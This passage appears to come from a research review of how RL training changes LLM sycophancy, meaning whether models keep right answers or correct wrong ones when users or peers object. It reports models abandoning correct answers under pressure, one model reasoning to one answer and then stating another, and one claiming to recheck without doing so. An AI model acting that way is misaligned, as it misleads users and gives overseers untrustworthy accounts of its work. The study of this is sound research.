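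Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, the chance of a match is at least e^(−H), where H = −Σ p(*y*) log p(*y*) is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. In the example, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, so this minimum rises from 50% to 72%.

The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. If training had instead raised the probability of 210 to 0.9, the model would have repeated the right answer just as often, and its capitulation rate would have been low even if it had not evaluated the user's objection.

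However, the argument assumes that a model draws every attempt from the same probabilities, whatever the user has said. Liu and colleagues justify this by arguing that single-turn training doesn't guarantee any skill at using feedback. But real models do react to users, and even after RLVR, Olmo 3 dropped a third of its right answers to easy questions under bare challenges. Sharp probabilities for the first answer therefore don't guarantee that a model will keep it.

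The tests of released checkpoints only partly support the repetition account. RLVR made Tülu 3 correct fewer of its wrong answers in mathematics, as the account predicts. But RLVR did not lower capitulation, which it should have done if it had simply made the model harder to move.

### A remedy for repetition

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is to put the request to try again into the training. The model gets several attempts at each problem, with a request to try again after each wrong answer, and the episode ends when it answers correctly. In the version with both of their adjustments, the reward is:

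reward = γ^*t* − λ × (1 − distinct answers / attempts)

Here *t* is the turn on which the model succeeds, and the first term is zero if it never does. The number γ is below 1, so early success earns more, and λ sets the penalty for repetition. With γ at 0.5, a model that answers 200, 190 and then 210 earns 0.125, while one that answers 200, 200 and then 210 earns 0.125 − λ/3.

Models trained with several attempts solved up to 14% more problems within five turns than single-turn models that had five independent attempts. During training with the repetition penalty, the share of non-repeated answers rose from 80% to over 90%. On the kind of problem it had trained on, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 79.7% within five turns after single-turn RL and 88.5% after multi-turn RL.

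Some of these gains require little judgement. On MMLU, single-turn RL lowered the same model's five-turn success rate from 75.2% to 66.8%, and multi-turn RL raised it to 85.2%. But MMLU questions have four options, so a model that is told after each wrong attempt that it was wrong can reach the answer within four attempts by never repeating an answer. On grade-school mathematics, where eliminating options doesn't help, the success rate rose only from 93.0% to 95.3%. *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* similarly found that multi-turn training added little on problems of that kind.

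The remedy could also make a model capitulate more often, because Liu and colleagues asked it to try again only after a wrong answer. They did not measure capitulation. Rewarding a model for responding well to challenges would require challenging its right answers too.

### Resisting wrong claims and accepting right ones

Prompts that make a model more resistant to wrong claims usually make it less willing to accept right ones. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured both effects in 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after reading scripted replies in which several other models all agreed on a different answer. That answer was wrong if the model had been right at first, and right if it had been wrong.

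Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it replaces with the right one. Without any special prompt, a unanimous wrong group overturned 22.8% of right answers on MMLU, 54.8% on GPQA and 71.0% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Hussain and Nielbo tried six methods of reducing conformity. The table shows how each changed resistance and receptivity on MMLU, in percentage points.

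| Method | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| **Devil's Advocate** | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| **Question Distillation** | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| **Empowered Persona** | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| **Anchored Reconsideration** | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| **Reflection** | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| **Reasoning first, subjects with derivable answers** | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| **Reasoning first, subjects that rely on recall** | +0.9 | −1.3 |

All five methods that required an immediate answer increased resistance and reduced receptivity. When resistance is plotted against receptivity, their results and the result with no method fall close to a straight line on each of the three datasets. Reflection increased resistance the most, by 7.9 points, but reduced receptivity by 15.3 points. In this test, where the group is right whenever the model is wrong, Reflection raises final accuracy only if more than about 66% of the model's initial answers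 are right (15.3 / (7.9 + 15.3) = 0.66).

Hussain and Nielbo designed Anchored Reconsideration to avoid this trade-off. It instructs the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it can name. They argue that it failed because a confident wrong group looks just like a confident right one. An instruction can make a model favour its own answer or the group's, but it can't supply evidence about which is correct.

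Working through the question does supply such evidence. When the models reasoned before answering, both rates rose on the 20 MMLU subjects whose answers can be derived, such as mathematics and physics, but neither changed clearly on the other 37. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing a similar pattern across the datasets, which would usually be a serious weakness, but a rater who knew only the written criterion placed 56 of the 57 subjects in the same groups. The estimate of the gain in receptivity is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

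Reasoning first improves both resistance and receptivity only if the model can complete the derivation; it isn't enough that the question can be worked out in principle. On GPQA, where the models averaged only 36.9% accuracy when answering alone, reasoning first raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10.0. Outcome-rewarded RL could plausibly help, because it increases the number of problems a model can solve. However, the study varied prompts, not training, and the pressure came from other models rather than a user.

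Two other papers report the same trade-off for a wider range of methods. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that sycophancy and useful updating rise and fall together across models, whether or not they were prompted to avoid sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* also found the trade-off in methods that retrain the model, often even when the training aimed to improve both behaviours. The trade-off may arise partly because the two behaviours rely on overlapping neurons and attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text). A drop in capitulation after RL is therefore weak evidence of better judgement unless the correction rate does not fall too.

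### How reply length affects the measurement

Short replies can make this trade-off seem to exist or look larger than it is. Lee trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to predict which of its wrong answers it would correct, then applied the classifier to right answers. When replies were cut short, the classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would drop, in all three models tested. When the model had 1,024 tokens to reply, the classifier didn't improve on predictions from the model's initial confidence. Correcting and capitulating therefore looked like a single tendency to change answers, but only when the model couldn't finish its reasoning.

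Even a generous limit on reply length can bias a comparison of checkpoints. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B dropped 38.7% of its right answers when its reply hit the limit and 12.4% when the reply finished. Because RL often lengthens a model's reasoning, the limit could make the trained model look more deferential.

Lee also gives a rule for when pushback raises accuracy. If *a* is the initial accuracy, *c* the correction rate and *k* the capitulation rate, then:

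change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

Pushback raises accuracy when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with 1,024 tokens, this threshold was 76% and initial accuracy was 66%, so pushback helped. If RL raised initial accuracy to 80% without changing either rate, the same pushback would lower accuracy by 2.2 points. The change in accuracy after pushback can therefore get worse even if the model responds to pushback exactly as before.

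### Correct reasoning with a changed answer

The optimistic position assumes that a model that rederives the right answer after a challenge will then give that answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested this assumption directly in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*. They had earlier hypothesized that a derivation anchors a model against social pressure.

They asked reasoning models a question, then challenged the answer eight times in random order, much as in their earlier study. After each challenge, the model reasoned and answered again. Qwen3-32B, one of the models tested, also judged which answer the reasoning reached, and it saw only the reasoning, without the question or the answer key. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B dropped a right answer, and how often its reasoning still reached the right answer the first time it dropped one.

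| Questions | Thinking mode | Right answers later dropped | Reasoning still right at the first drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge** | On | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| **General knowledge** | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| **MMLU-Pro** | On | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| **MMLU-Pro** | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% |
| **Grade-school mathematics** | On | 4.3% | 32.0% |

In one case, the user asked only "Are you sure?" The model reasoned that its first answer, C, was right, then told the user that the answer was D.

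Multiplying the two rates gives the share of right answers that the model dropped with and without correct reasoning. On the general-knowledge questions with thinking on, it dropped about 6% despite reasoning correctly and another 6% when its reasoning had gone wrong or reached no clear conclusion. With thinking off, these figures were about 4% and 26%. Thinking therefore prevented most of the cases where the reasoning also failed, which supports part of the optimistic position. But it did not prevent the cases where the model reasoned correctly and still changed its answer. If the model can complete a derivation, endorse its result and then state a different answer, trust in the derivation can't be enough to protect the answer.

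Li and colleagues read the contrast as evidence that a separate reasoning channel causes the gap between reasoning and answer. But most of the rise from 12.8% to 50.7% comes from the drop in the other kind of failure. Replies written with thinking off may also contain less reasoning for the judge to assess. There are too few results from other models to settle this. In GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons in a separate channel, the reasoning was still right in 52.9% of first drops on MMLU-Pro, but there were only 17.

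Qwen3-32B was judging its own reasoning here, but errors by the judge probably don't explain the result. GPT-4o independently reread 100 cases in which Qwen3-32B had judged the reasoning right but the answer was wrong. It found the same conclusion in 86, no clear conclusion in 13 and a different one in 1. Li and colleagues also stopped the model just before it named an option and checked the probability of each possible letter. The right letter was the most probable in 84% of these cases. They conclude that the failure occurs as the model writes its final answer. The failure was concentrated in rounds where the user had suggested a particular wrong option.

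Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to match the conclusion of its reasoning. This fixed 13% of the general-knowledge answers it was applied to and spoiled 56%. They suggest that reasoning written under pressure also mentions the user's option, so the rewritten answer can use that option instead of the conclusion.

Outcome-based RL rewards a model for stating the correct answer, so it should strengthen the link between reasoning and answer on ordinary problems. But no user argues for a different answer during that training. It is also unclear which training stage left the weakness in Qwen3-32B, whose last stage of RL included a reward model trained on human preferences.

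### What trust in a derivation would look like

Huang and Zhang came closest to a direct test of trust in a derivation by replacing a model's previous answer with a text they had written. Each question was whether a counter would end above or below some number after many rounds of simple arithmetic. Some texts gave the full correct working, while others gave only the final value and verdict. With only the value and verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned the right answer 17 to 32 points more often with pushback than without it. With the full working, the increase was 4 to 6 points.

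Sonnet also distinguished correct derivations from faulty ones to some extent. The researchers introduced an error in one round and carried it through to a wrong answer. When the user wrote "I don't think your answer is right", Sonnet corrected the faulty derivation 57% of the time and abandoned the correct one only 6% of the time. When the user wrote "Are you sure?", the rates were 38% and 4%. In a sample of Sonnet's replies to the faulty version, 39% identified the bad round or its true value, and all of those corrected the answer.

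But the faulty working still protected the wrong answer, which Sonnet corrected 29 and 41 points less often than a wrong value given without working. Length alone also offered some protection, since a text that only claimed to have checked the result provided between a third and three quarters of the benefit of the full correct working. On a new set of programs, correct working no longer clearly helped Sonnet, but faulty working again protected wrong answers.

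A reply that mentions rechecking is weak evidence that the model rechecked anything. In one transcript, Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated a final value of 93 (the true value was 87) and correctly said that this was below 93.5. After the user disagreed, it said it would start over, but it showed no new calculation and reported 94.

Comparing a checkpoint from before RL with one from after it, with enough room to reason, could distinguish trust in a derivation from mere resistance to change. The two explanations predict different results:

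| Measurement | RL taught the model to trust sound working | RL only made the model harder to move |
|---|---|---|
| **Capitulation rate** | Falls mainly on questions the model can work out | Falls on recall questions as well |
| **Correction rate** | Holds steady or rises | Falls |
| **Planted derivation with an error** | The model finds the error more often and changes its answer | The model defends it as readily as a correct derivation |
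| **New reasoning that contradicts the first answer** | The stated answer follows the new reasoning | The model repeats its first answer |

When a model solves more problems, the ones it still gets wrong are harder, so researchers should compare correction rates only on questions that both checkpoints first answered wrongly. Likewise, they should compare capitulation rates only on questions that both first answered correctly.

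## What happens when training includes someone who disagrees

Standard outcome-rewarded RL doesn't include objections to the model's answers, but a developer can add them. After the model answers, a scripted user or another model disagrees, and the developer scores the model's next answer against the answer key. What the model learns depends on how often the challenger is right.

### What a correctness reward teaches about objections

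The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability 0.8. After an objection, the model can keep its answer or revise it, and it earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Revising a right answer always makes it wrong, and revising a wrong answer corrects it half the time.

If the challenger objects equally often to right and wrong answers, 80% of the objections follow a right answer. Always keeping the answer then earns 0.8 on average, and always revising it earns 0.1. If the challenger objects only to wrong answers, keeping earns nothing and revising earns 0.5. If the challenger objects to every wrong answer and a quarter of the right ones, half of the objections follow a right answer, so keeping earns 0.5 and revising earns 0.25.

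In general, let *q* be the share of objections that follow a right answer and *s* the chance that revising a wrong answer succeeds. Keeping earns *q* and revising earns (1 − *q*) × *s*, so keeping pays when:

*q* > *s* / (1 + *s*)

With *s* = 0.5, the threshold is one third. A challenger who objects to every wrong answer reaches that threshold by also objecting to one in eight right answers. This applies Lee's break-even rule to a model that abandons every answer that is challenged.

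Neither habit requires any judgement. A third habit is to recheck the work. Suppose a model that does this keeps 95% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. The table shows the average reward for each habit.

| The challenger objects to | Always keep | Always revise | Recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers only** | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| **Right and wrong answers equally often** | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
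| **Every wrong answer and a quarter of right ones** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| **Every wrong answer and a tenth of right ones** | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| **Wrong answers only** | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Rechecking earns the most reward when between about 10% and 89% of objections follow a right answer. Above that range, a correctness reward favours always keeping the answer, and below it, always giving in. The share of objections that follow a right answer also changes during training. If the model's first answers become 95% accurate, a challenger who objects to everything is wrong 95% of the time, and always keeping the answer earns slightly more than rechecking (0.95 against 0.92).

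### Training with peers who disagree

The most detailed test of RL with dissenters is *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025), in which the dissenters are other quiz players instead of a user. Its benchmark, KAIROS, uses 3,000 multiple-choice questions on reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creativity. A model first answers each question alone. It then sees the question again as part of a quiz contest, with the answers of three to six other players and a record of four earlier rounds.

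The researchers base the players' answers on the model's original answer. Each player, with equal probability, repeats that answer or opposes it in one of two ways. If the model was right, a player who dissents gives either the most or the least plausible wrong option. If the model was wrong, a dissenter gives either the correct answer or a different wrong one. A dissenter is therefore right only when the model was wrong, and then only half the time. At the models' average starting accuracy of 55%, a dissenter is right between a fifth and a quarter of the time.

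KAIROS has three main measures. Resistance is 100% minus the capitulation rate, and utility is the correction rate. Robustness is the relative change in accuracy once the other players appear:

robustness = (accuracy with peers − accuracy alone) / accuracy alone

Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion. They used GRPO on 10,000 separate questions, with either the question and the contest in the prompt or the question alone. Training for the versions in the table rewarded correct answers and did not penalize agreeing with anyone. The figures average the published scores over the five models and nine datasets.

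| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers | Change in points | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 55.0% | 51.2% | −3.8 | −6.9% |
| **RL without peers** | 67.0% | 56.7% | −10.3 | −15.4% |
| **RL with peers** | 65.6% | 60.7% | −4.9 | −7.5% |

RL without peers raised accuracy both when models answered alone and when they answered with peers, but it nearly tripled the drop in accuracy that peers caused. RL with peers kept that drop close to its original size, though accuracy when answering alone was 1.4 points lower than after RL without peers. In all five models, the drop was smaller after training with peers than after training without them.

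Song and colleagues stress in the abstract and conclusion that RL with peers reduced robustness compared with the untrained models, but in the results section they write that robustness stayed comparable. Both descriptions fit the average, which went from −6.9% to −7.5%. The loss shrank in the two larger Qwen models and grew in the other three models. It grew most in the smallest Qwen, which before training had gained slightly from seeing its peers' answers.

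Higher accuracy could explain most of the increase in loss after RL without peers, because a more accurate model has more right answers to lose. A model that always drops 25% of its right answers and corrects 22% of its wrong ones would lose 3.9 points at 55% accuracy and 9.5 points at 67%. The larger loss therefore doesn't prove that the models became more deferential. But accuracy can't explain the gap between the two trained versions, which are almost equally accurate when answering alone, so putting peers in the training did change how the models used other players' answers.

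The change seems to have come mainly through correction. Song and colleagues report that GRPO improved utility and changed resistance by no more than one percentage point. SFT on the same kind of contest lowered resistance by about 16 points and raised utility by less than 7, and accuracy with peers fell to about 45%. After SFT, models did well when a peer offered the right answer but often did worse than before when all the peers who disagreed with them were wrong, as one would expect if they had learned to copy.

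### When only the model's mistakes go into training

Song and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment close to the last row of the calculation, though they present it as a test of data filtering. They trained models with peers only on questions the model had originally answered wrongly. In this training set, a peer who agrees with the model's original answer is always wrong, and one who disagrees is right half the time. A correctness reward should then teach the model to distrust peers who agree with it and follow those who disagree.

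The three Qwen models behaved as this predicts. After training on all questions, peers lowered the models' accuracy by 4.5 points on average. After training only on initially wrong answers, peers lowered it by 17.5 points, from 68.2% to 50.8%. Without peers, the models' accuracy was nearly the same in both cases, so this comparison avoids the problem of unequal starting points. After training only on questions where the model had been less confident, the loss was 12.2 points.

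Song and colleagues suggest that filtering removed diversity that the models needed to generalize. Smaller training sets may explain part of the loss, since the low-confidence set contained fewer questions. But the loss was greatest in the set where dissent was most often right, which fits the calculation better than it fits a shortage of data alone.

Peer pressure is an imperfect substitute for pushback from a user. The model sees the other players' answers along with the question but doesn't see its own earlier answer, so it has no position in the conversation to defend. A group can also apply more pressure than a single user. When Hussain and Nielbo varied the size of the group, one wrong peer overturned 11.2% of right answers on MMLU, about half as many as a unanimous group of four. Earlier rounds also affected the untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen, which kept 67.5% of its right answers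 against plausible wrong ones from players who had always disagreed with it, but only 54.0% when those players had always agreed with it.

### A request to look again after every answer

In an older experiment, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained two early Gemini models to solve a problem, read an instruction and try again. After every first answer, right or wrong, they told the model that there might be an error in its solution and asked it to correct any error. This resembles a bare challenge, though it is more polite than most and is phrased as an instruction rather than a disagreement.

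When the researchers rewarded only the correctness of the second answer, the model soon learned to keep its first answer. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the difference between them did not increase. Kumar and colleagues explain that the model can earn equally high rewards on the training problems by improving a weak first answer or by getting the first answer right and changing nothing. The calculation adds a reason to expect the second strategy, because when every answer is questioned and most are right, rechecking earns only slightly more than always keeping the first answer, and that advantage disappears as first answers improve.

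Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model learns to give better second answers while a strong penalty holds its first answers close to those of the original model, so mistakes remain for it to practise on. In the second, it trains on both answers, with a bonus added to the reward for the second:

bonus = α × (second answer's correctness − first answer's correctness)

Correctness is 1 or 0, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the total reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for leaving a wrong answer wrong, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. In the calculation, this would raise the advantage of rechecking over always keeping from 0.04 to 0.12. The bonus rewards progress towards the right answer and does not penalize agreement itself.

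The table below shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. Kumar and colleagues report that the share of all problems where a right answer became wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share where a wrong answer became right rose from 4.6% to 5.8%. The rates in the table are these figures divided by the share of first answers that were right or wrong, respectively.

| | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected |
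|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% |
| **After SCoRe** | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% |

The model therefore corrected more of its wrong answers and almost stopped abandoning right ones. For programming, the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from about 9% to 6%, and the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from about 17% to 32%. These are old models, and nobody in the experiment argued for a wrong answer. The result shows that RL can improve both rates together, but not that the improvement would hold against an insistent user.

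Kumar and colleagues also trained a version on single attempts only. Its accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.4% when it was asked to look again, a loss of 2.4 points compared with 11.2 before training. This is some of the better evidence for the optimistic position, since ordinary RL on correct answers removed most of the loss. But the model may just have repeated its first answers, which can't be ruled out because the paper doesn't report how many right answers this version dropped and how many wrong ones it corrected.

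In KAIROS, RL without peers instead increased the loss. The tests differ in that Kumar and colleagues' instruction contained no alternative answer, whereas the quiz players proposed specific ones. The subject alone doesn't explain the different results, because after RL without peers, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen fell from 81.4% to 67.6% on competition mathematics when players disagreed.

### Objections only after mistakes

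Several training schemes send feedback only when the model is wrong, including the "try again" training that rewarded models for not repeating themselves. Liu and colleagues tested three forms of it in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. All used correctness as the basis of the reward, with no penalty for agreement. In one, a correct final answer earned 1 and the update reinforced every reply in the conversation, including the wrong ones. In another, the update covered only the last reply. The third reduced the reward with each turn *t* needed:

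reward = 1 / log₂(*t* + 1)

A model earns 1 if it solves the problem in one turn, 0.63 if it needs two, and 0.5 if it needs three.

None of the three forms clearly improved the model's ability to reach the right answer over eight turns. The first two also made it worse at answering without feedback. They rewarded success on the last turn as much as on the first, which weakened the incentive to get the first answer right. Reducing the reward for late success largely removed this side effect. The model still corrected wrong answers under all three forms, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also learned to give up right ones. The calculation and the filtered KAIROS runs both suggest that it might have.

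### Objections only after right answers

The opposite design challenges the model only when its answer is right. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) define Type-1 sycophancy as giving in to such a challenge and Type-2 as adopting an error in the user's question. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models with ordinary GRPO and with their own method, SMART.

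SMART first searches for good reasoning. It builds a tree of possible continuations, exploring more branches where the model is less certain of the next word. Each completed line of reasoning earns a reward for a correct final answer, plus a smaller reward at each step for progress. Progress is the fall in the model's uncertainty about the correct answer *Y*:

progress at step *t* = H(*Y* | reasoning up to step *t* − 1) − H(*Y* | reasoning up to step *t*)

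H is entropy. For example, if a step narrows four equally likely answers to two, entropy falls by ln 2, or 0.69. RL then trains the model on these lines of reasoning. Neither SMART nor GRPO penalizes agreement directly.

To check for stubbornness, the researchers took 1,000 questions that each model had answered wrongly, hesitantly suggested the correct answer, and counted how often the model accepted it. The table shows the results of both tests.

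| | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy without a challenge** | 55.6% | 51.9% | 57.8% |
| **Accuracy after a challenge: untrained** | 12.4% | 18.3% | 13.2% |
| **Accuracy after a challenge: GRPO** | 36.6% | 30.8% | 45.2% |
| **Accuracy after a challenge: SMART** | 51.6% | 50.2% | 59.6% |
| **Accepts a correct suggestion: step-by-step prompt, no training** | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
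| **Accepts a correct suggestion: GRPO** | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| **Accepts a correct suggestion: SMART** | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

GRPO made the models much better at withstanding a challenge, but they accepted only 36 to 50% of correct suggestions, compared with 61 to 75% for models that had no such training and were only prompted to think step by step. The GRPO models may have learned to reject challenges because the challengers in training were always wrong. SMART mostly avoided this problem, possibly because its step-by-step reward favours reasoning that identifies the answer. An acceptance rate for the untrained models under their usual prompt would make the comparison stronger.

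The resistance learned through GRPO also depended on the wording of the challenge. Beigi and colleagues reworded the training challenge so that the user hesitantly called the answer incorrect instead of asking whether the model was sure. With GRPO, Llama 2's accuracy after the challenge fell from 36.6% with the old wording to 16.7% with the new. The untrained model had scored 12.4% with the old wording. With SMART, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 38.9%. A model that had learned to rely on its own working should not have been so sensitive to a paraphrase, so testing it only with the challenge used in training would overstate its resistance.

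Training with both right and wrong challengers is the obvious way to correct a bias toward either resisting or accepting persuasion. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compares training models only to resist bad persuasion, only to accept good persuasion, or on a balanced mix. Models trained on only one task overcorrected and did worse on the other, and only the mix consistently improved both.

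### Penalizing agreement directly

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) added an explicit penalty for agreement. They wrote two opposed passages of evidence for each of 800 questions in mathematics, physics, politics and matters of opinion. In the pressured prompts, someone with low, medium or high authority asserted the same view whichever passage the model had read. That view matched the evidence half the time, so a model could not do well by always resisting or always yielding.

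GRPO training, which follows a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses a reward with five parts. Three reward a reply for not contradicting the answer the model gave without pressure, for following the passage, and for taking the position the passage supports when the authority disagrees with the passage. A fourth rewards factual correctness in mathematics and physics. The fifth subtracts points for hedging and for endorsing the authority's view. A separate language model, trained to recognize whether texts contradict or agree with each other, supplies most of the scores.

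Averaged over seven models, training raised how often models kept the stance they took without pressure from 96.1% to 97.2% of replies on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinions. These rates were already high, so there was little room for improvement. In a separate test, where the prompt suggested a wrong answer, five models each went along with it less often after training. The drop was 16 to 17 percentage points in each model, for example from 71.5% to 55.0% in Llama 3.1. When asked "Are you sure?", the models gave way in 0 to 6% of cases before training and 0 to 2% after.

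Those starting rates are hard to reconcile with Beigi and colleagues' results. Both studies use the same benchmark, yet Beigi and colleagues' untrained Mistral fell from 51.9% accuracy to 18.3% after a challenge, while Mohsin and colleagues report that Mistral gave way 6.2% of the time. Differences in scoring or model version could explain the gap. The small improvement on "Are you sure?" is therefore weak evidence that the method would help a model that gives way often.

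Removing only the agreement penalty from the reward raised Llama 3.1's score for hedging and agreement from 0 to 0.29 but barely changed its measured drift under pressure, which went from 0.031 to 0.034. Removing only the comparison to the unpressured answer raised drift from 0.031 to 0.155. Most of the resistance therefore came from rewarding the model for giving the same answer with and without pressure, while the penalty mainly prevented vague, agreeable replies.

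The penalty applies even when the asserted view is correct, so it could have taught the models to contradict people who were right. This did not happen in the conversations where the evidence supported the authority. Llama 3.1 kept its stance there in 98.4% of factual cases, up from 97.9%. But the reward uses the model's unpressured answer as the standard, even in the part labelled factual correctness, so if that answer is wrong, the training rewards the model for defending it. The experiment tested whether models follow opposing evidence, so it does not show whether they can still find their own mistakes after a user objects.

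### Training without an answer key

A newer approach puts a user's stated view in the training prompt and uses no answer key at all. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had a model answer true-or-false questions several times each and predict, with every answer, how the rest of the group would respond. GRPO then rewarded each response by the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from research on surveys. For a response that gives answer *k*:

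score = log(actual share answering *k* / predicted share answering *k*) + accuracy of its own prediction

The predicted share is an average over the group. Suppose 75% of the responses answer "true" and the predicted share for "true" is 60% in every response. A "true" response gets ln(0.75/0.60) = 0.22 for its answer, and a "false" response gets ln(0.25/0.40) = −0.47. The second term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The rule therefore rewards answers that are more common than the group's average prediction, and the score doesn't use the answer key or the user's view.

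The share of answers that flipped under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large group and under their assumptions about how the model forms beliefs, a sycophantic response gets a lower reward on average than an honest one. Removing the prediction term eliminated the benefit. A related rule also worked. It requires no predictions but, like the original, gives rarer answers a higher reward, so the researchers conjecture that this extra reward is what reduces sycophancy.

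GRPO with a reward for correct answers did about as well in the same setting. This result matters more for outcome-rewarded RL, because it means an ordinary correctness reward, with no penalty for agreement, can greatly reduce deference when the training prompts contain a user's opinion. Accuracy also rose, which shows that the models did not merely keep the answers they would have given anyway. The result is weaker evidence about correction, because a flip rate combines changes in both directions. True-or-false questions also make it easy to learn a rule about the user's view that would not carry over to a long argument about a calculation.
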